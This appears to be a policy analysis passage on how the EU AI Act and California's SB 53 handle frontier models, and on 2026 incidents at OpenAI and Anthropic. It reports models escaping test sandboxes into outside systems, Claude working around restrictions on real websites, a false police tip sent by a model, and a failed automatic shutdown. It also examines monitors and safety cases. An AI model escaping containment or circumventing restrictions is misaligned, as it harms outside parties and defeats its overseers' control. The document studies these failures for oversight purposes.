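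The EU already has a scientific panel, set up by the AI Act, that could watch for this. It has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The panel can send the Commission a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", about a model that it thinks poses systemic risk. But the Act doesn't specify any test result that would oblige the panel to send one.

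The main shaping action is to adjust the compute threshold so that it keeps tracking ability. The Commission must do this when necessary, and may also add further thresholds. It would use a "delegated act", a rule that the Commission writes under powers in an existing law. After it adopts one, the European Parliament and national governments have three months to object and can extend this by three more. If drafting took six months and the objection period were extended, the change would take a year. At Ho and colleagues' rate, the compute needed for the same ability would fall to about a third in that time, so the Commission should base the new threshold on the compute expected to be needed when it takes effect.

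California's process for changing its definitions is slower. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Ordinary California statutes take effect the January after they are enacted, so a change based on the first recommendations would normally take effect in January 2028.

The EU's hedging action is to let the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert, based on criteria such as the model's abilities, number of users and access to tools. Parliament doesn't have to vote, and the developer must wait six months to ask for a reassessment. Designation could be much faster than changing the threshold, but somebody must first notice the model and gather evidence about it. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the 140 people at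 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, worked on AI safety.

California could hedge by giving a state agency a similar power to add models. SB 53, as signed, gives no agency that power.

### Does the AI Act cover a model still in testing?

Incidents at two AI companies in the summer of 2026 tested the assumption about market release. OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) reports that OpenAI found that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident.

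The AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation, meant to gather data on how a system performs. The escapes reached the real world at Hugging Face, but OpenAI had intended its test to stay inside a simulation, so a lawyer for the company could argue that they were accidents and not real-world testing.

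*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, who calls the Act product legislation, built around the moment when a product enters the market. That explains why the Act contains so little about models that do damage before anyone sells them.

The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that developers must manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. The law's wording gives this some support, because developers of systemic-risk models must assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. But it is unclear whether that duty can apply before a model's release, because another article excludes testing at that stage from the law.

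Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines the arguments over whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The arguments against coverage are that the rules for general-purpose models refer to placing them on the market, and that the definition of such models excludes those used for research before release. The argument for coverage relies on a passage in the Act's preamble, under which a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service can include supplying it for the developer's own use in the EU.

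He concludes that the Act arguably covers most internal use. It would exempt models developed and used solely for scientific research, which he distinguishes from research aimed at a product, and testing before a company starts using a model internally. So even on this fairly broad reading, the Act might apply to OpenAI's research model if employees already relied on it for their work before the incident, but probably would not if they were still only testing it.

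A company whose staff used a model only in California might also argue that this was not its "own use in the Union". The Commission could reply that people in the EU used the model's output, which can also bring an AI system under the Act. Law firms had generally advised that the rules did not cover purely internal use. Weil gives two exceptions, for models that are essential to providing a product or service and for models that affect people's rights.

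### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Constantin (2026), summarising a Euronews report in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to leading developers, the office asked, among other things, whether they run models in environments the models can't escape. Several lawyers said that the research exemption put such testing outside the law's scope.

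As of 6 December, the Commission had still not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings might begin in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which suggests that officials intend to test the broader reading. A company that breaches the Act can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

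If the Commission opens a case in December or January, it will do so five or six months after OpenAI disclosed the breach in July. That is quick for a competition case but slow compared with the pace of AI progress, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores between July and November showed.

Even if the Commission wins, its strongest powers may not be much use here. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but that does little about a model the company never intended to sell. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer could also shut down the model and carry on with another. He suggested that regulators might instead require limits on internet access until the developer fixes the safety problem. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has enough legal power but needs more political backing,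 money and expertise.

### Preparing for danger before release

Regulators could look for signs that danger is moving inside companies by tracking how long developers use their best models before releasing them, how much of their research AI carries out, and how often models escape from tests. Some of these signs have already appeared. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release in 2023, and Anthropic's pause on general releases will keep its strongest models inside the company for longer.

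Incident reports should be the best signpost, but both laws define incidents mainly by the harm they cause. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" involves something like a death, a major disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, although a separate category covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A company might therefore not have to report an escape that does no damage, even though such an escape would be an ideal warning. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) similarly argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

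Lawmakers could fix this by requiring reports of near misses, such as any unauthorised contact between a model under test and an outside system. Aviation regulators collect near-miss reports for the same reason.

A shaping action would reduce the chance that an unreleased model can do serious harm. Governments could require developers to show that their test environments are secure before testing a model's hacking skills, and to keep those environments off the internet. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, already asks developers to manage risks throughout a model's life. As a hedge, legislators could state plainly that the AI Act applies once a model under test reaches someone else's computer, and give the AI Office the power to halt the testing.

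The table shows which tools the laws already contain. The EU reporting deadlines come from the code of practice because the Act's only timing requirement is "without undue delay".

| Existing tool | Role in the five steps | How fast it can work |
|---|---|---|
| EU: notice of a model above the line | Signpost | Two weeks |
| EU: report of a serious incident | Signpost | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
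| California: report of a critical safety incident | Signpost | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| California: summary of risks from internal use | Signpost | Normally every three months |
| EU: change to the compute line | Shaping action | Three to six months after the Commission adopts it |
| California: change to the compute line | Shaping action | A year or more |
| EU: designation of a model below the line | Hedging action | No fixed minimum, but it needs evidence |
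| EU: order to restrict or recall a model | Hedging action | Depends on an investigation; doubtful for unreleased models |

Regulators can receive information within days if someone reports it, but most of their ways to act on it take months. In May 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and OpenAI did not file the report that the AI Act required, according to Soares. On 8 July, the EU adopted amendments to the Act, which left the 10²⁵ compute threshold and the exclusion for testing unchanged. A prompt report would have given the Commission several weeks' warning before the adoption, though that may have been too late for negotiators to reopen a text they had nearly finished.

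## Loss of containment at AI companies in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had set capability thresholds, tested their models against them and promised safeguards. In 2026, models at both companies reached real computer systems during training and testing, a danger that the thresholds did not cover.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cyber-security, and AI research that improves AI itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes known routes to severe harm much more dangerous, and OpenAI must have safeguards against that harm before releasing the model. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards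 even during development. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In cyber-security, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, and the framework required it to "halt further development" until it did.

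OpenAI also warned in the framework that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might escape its sandbox, the closed environment in which a company runs untested models. But it listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards only as "research categories", which it would study without setting thresholds, so it had no agreed way to measure how close a model was to escaping.

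### Two alarms in the summer

The July break-in at Hugging Face began during an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, and they also got into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the test could show everything they could do.

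An internal service at OpenAI became unstable on 4 July, and the company began a security response the next day, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company did not discover the agents attacking Hugging Face until 20 July.

OpenAI had assumed that the test environment would hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, which were staff use and the training of its most advanced models. The monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

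OpenAI largely improvised its response. It stopped its advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in research, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

The second alarm came on 7 August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's tool use. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI's framework required the slowdown.

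The research model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. Astra had no part in the attack.

When OpenAI announced the training pause on 18 August, it gave both the incident and Astra as reasons for slowing down. But Kahn says the pause began in late July, before the finding about Astra. If he is right, the incident led to the training pause, and the threshold led only to the restrictions on Astra.

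OpenAI also applied the threshold less strictly than the framework's wording suggests. Some training of Astra continued under the new rules, and the company released the model at the start of September, less than four weeks after the warning. OpenAI could argue that it never confirmed Astra was Critical, or that the stricter rules supplied the missing safeguards. Neither August post makes clear which argument it relied on.

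### The escape of 20 September

OpenAI's August rules set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity.

On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, reached a public chatbot on the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert, five times as long as the rules gave staff to decide, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

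IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the two assumptions behind the run. The company had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption failed and the second held. The plan also depended on the run stopping soon after an alert, which did not happen. OpenAI did not list this third assumption in the passage that IANS quotes.

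The August rules had provided for stopping a single run. OpenAI went further and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and carried out more attacks on its own defences. OpenAI itself judged whether it had met these conditions.

Kahn also reports that Transluce, an independent research group, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, the same weekend as the chatbot problem.

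### Anthropic's tests and the false police tip

Anthropic's first incidents began when a misunderstanding with a testing partner left hacking tests connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The company found the incidents by searching old records (481 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*) and traced all four to tests built by the same partner.

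The models' belief that they were in a simulation does not fully explain what they did. Anthropic edited the record of one test to make it clearer that the target was real, and its model Mythos 5 still attacked. In the same assessment, Anthropic stressed that the models kept to the exercises they were given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid their actions.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safeguard the company built afterwards. If a model tries to escape from a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

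On 9 October Anthropic reported a different problem in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping, so the assumption that failed was about how the model would behave. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, apparently another improvised response.

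In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, and a threshold for dangerous ability would not have flagged this one. If Anthropic had noticed the tip at once, it could have restricted internet access in July instead of October.

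### OpenAI's new measures

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The table sorts the main measures by the part they would play in assumption-based planning.

| Measure | Role | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet in frontier training | Shaping action | Covers only the research stage |
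| OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment | Signpost, and a shaping action when staff fix what they find | A newer model may find a gap that the testers missed |
| Monitoring of all frontier models in research and staff use | Signpost | Uses a lot of computing power, roughly 20% on top of the work monitored, by OpenAI's August estimate |
| A halt to model output within 35 seconds | Hedging action | The 35 seconds start only after a decision to stop |
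| Safety reviews before wider use | Shaping action | The company reviews its own models |
| Safety cases | A record of the assumptions | The record can go out of date |

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported in October that the company's own agents had escaped from strengthened environments during containment tests and found new routes to the internet. It is much better for OpenAI to learn this from a test, but the results show that it is still unsafe to assume an environment is closed.

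The fast halt addresses September's other failure. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research job that runs a model. The system also stops the models' output if the system itself fails, which is a sensible precaution after the failed shutdown. With September's timings, an automatic halt triggered by the alert would have stopped the agent after 15 minutes and 35 seconds, almost all of it spent on detection.

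That could still be slow for a large group of agents. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem. If each took one action every five seconds, a rate chosen only for illustration, they would take 70,000 actions in 35 seconds and almost 1.9 million before the automatic halt took effect. Faster detection would therefore help much more than eliminating the 35 seconds, which OpenAI is also working on.

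Staff use is riskier in one respect, because models at this stage can access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI relies more heavily at this stage on monitoring and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend). The models have passed extra tests by then, but OpenAI acknowledges that in research it cannot yet depend on alignment alone to prevent harm.

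### How a safety case goes stale

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to older industries where accidents can be deadly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release. Safety during development is important here because the escapes happened before release.

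A safety case breaks one main claim into smaller claims that people can check. For a training run like September's, the main claim might be that the model will not harm anyone outside the company. That depends on three others: the model cannot reach the internet, an alert will go off if it does, and the run will then stop in time. The evidence that the model cannot reach the internet might be a month of failed attempts to break out. The safety case should state that this evidence applies only to the network as it was that month, and only to models no better at escaping than the ones that tried.

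A safety case goes stale when those conditions change and nobody revises it. An engineer might connect a new service, or the company might start training a stronger model. The number of tasks also matters. If each task has an independent chance p of finding a gap, the chance that at least one of n tasks finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the chance of an escape on each task is one in 100,000. In a trial of 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one escape is about 1%. In a training run of 100,000 tasks, it is about 63%, even though the model and the network are the same. A good safety case would therefore set limits on the model's ability, the network and the number of tasks, and would lapse if the company exceeded any of them.

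OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes making structured safety documents compulsory before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability makes AI systems behave in more complicated ways. Three days earlier, OpenAI had used the term "safety case" for its document on the run that escaped, so that document was probably less rigorous than a safety case for an aircraft or a nuclear reactor.

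### Did the thresholds help?

One reading of these events is that the thresholds were poorly suited to preventing escapes. They measure what a model can do, but an escape also depends on the model's environment. A weak model can get out through a connection that somebody left open by mistake. Setting the bar at thousands of casualties also kept attention on disasters, while the actual incidents were much smaller. The thresholds also added to the danger, since companies have to test a model's hacking skills to find out whether it has crossed one, and some of the escapes happened during hacking tests.

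Alternatively, threshold policies may have built up the staff and procedures that made a quick response possible. OpenAI already had a Safety Advisory Group that reviewed reports on models' abilities and safeguards. In December 2025, the company was recruiting a head of preparedness to run tests and set thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In May 2026, it published a further framework, written for new legal requirements, which covered loss of control and incident response (OpenAI, 2026). One of the staff who publicly explained the September pause had "Preparedness" in his job title.

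This second reading fits the response to Astra, where a threshold led to new restrictions within a day, but it fits the other incidents less well. OpenAI took more than two weeks in July to discover the attack on Hugging Face, and the monitoring that quickly caught the September escape followed rules written after that attack. Anthropic had the older threshold policy but took two months to detect and report the false police tip. A company with good security engineers and no thresholds might have responded just as well, but there is no comparable case to check.

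OpenAI concluded in August that it needed to go beyond the framework, though it still used measures of ability. Its new rules required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol was trained or tested with tools. This is a reasonable way to decide where to use the most expensive protection. But the false police tip came from a much weaker model, so any model that can act on the internet also needs some basic monitoring.
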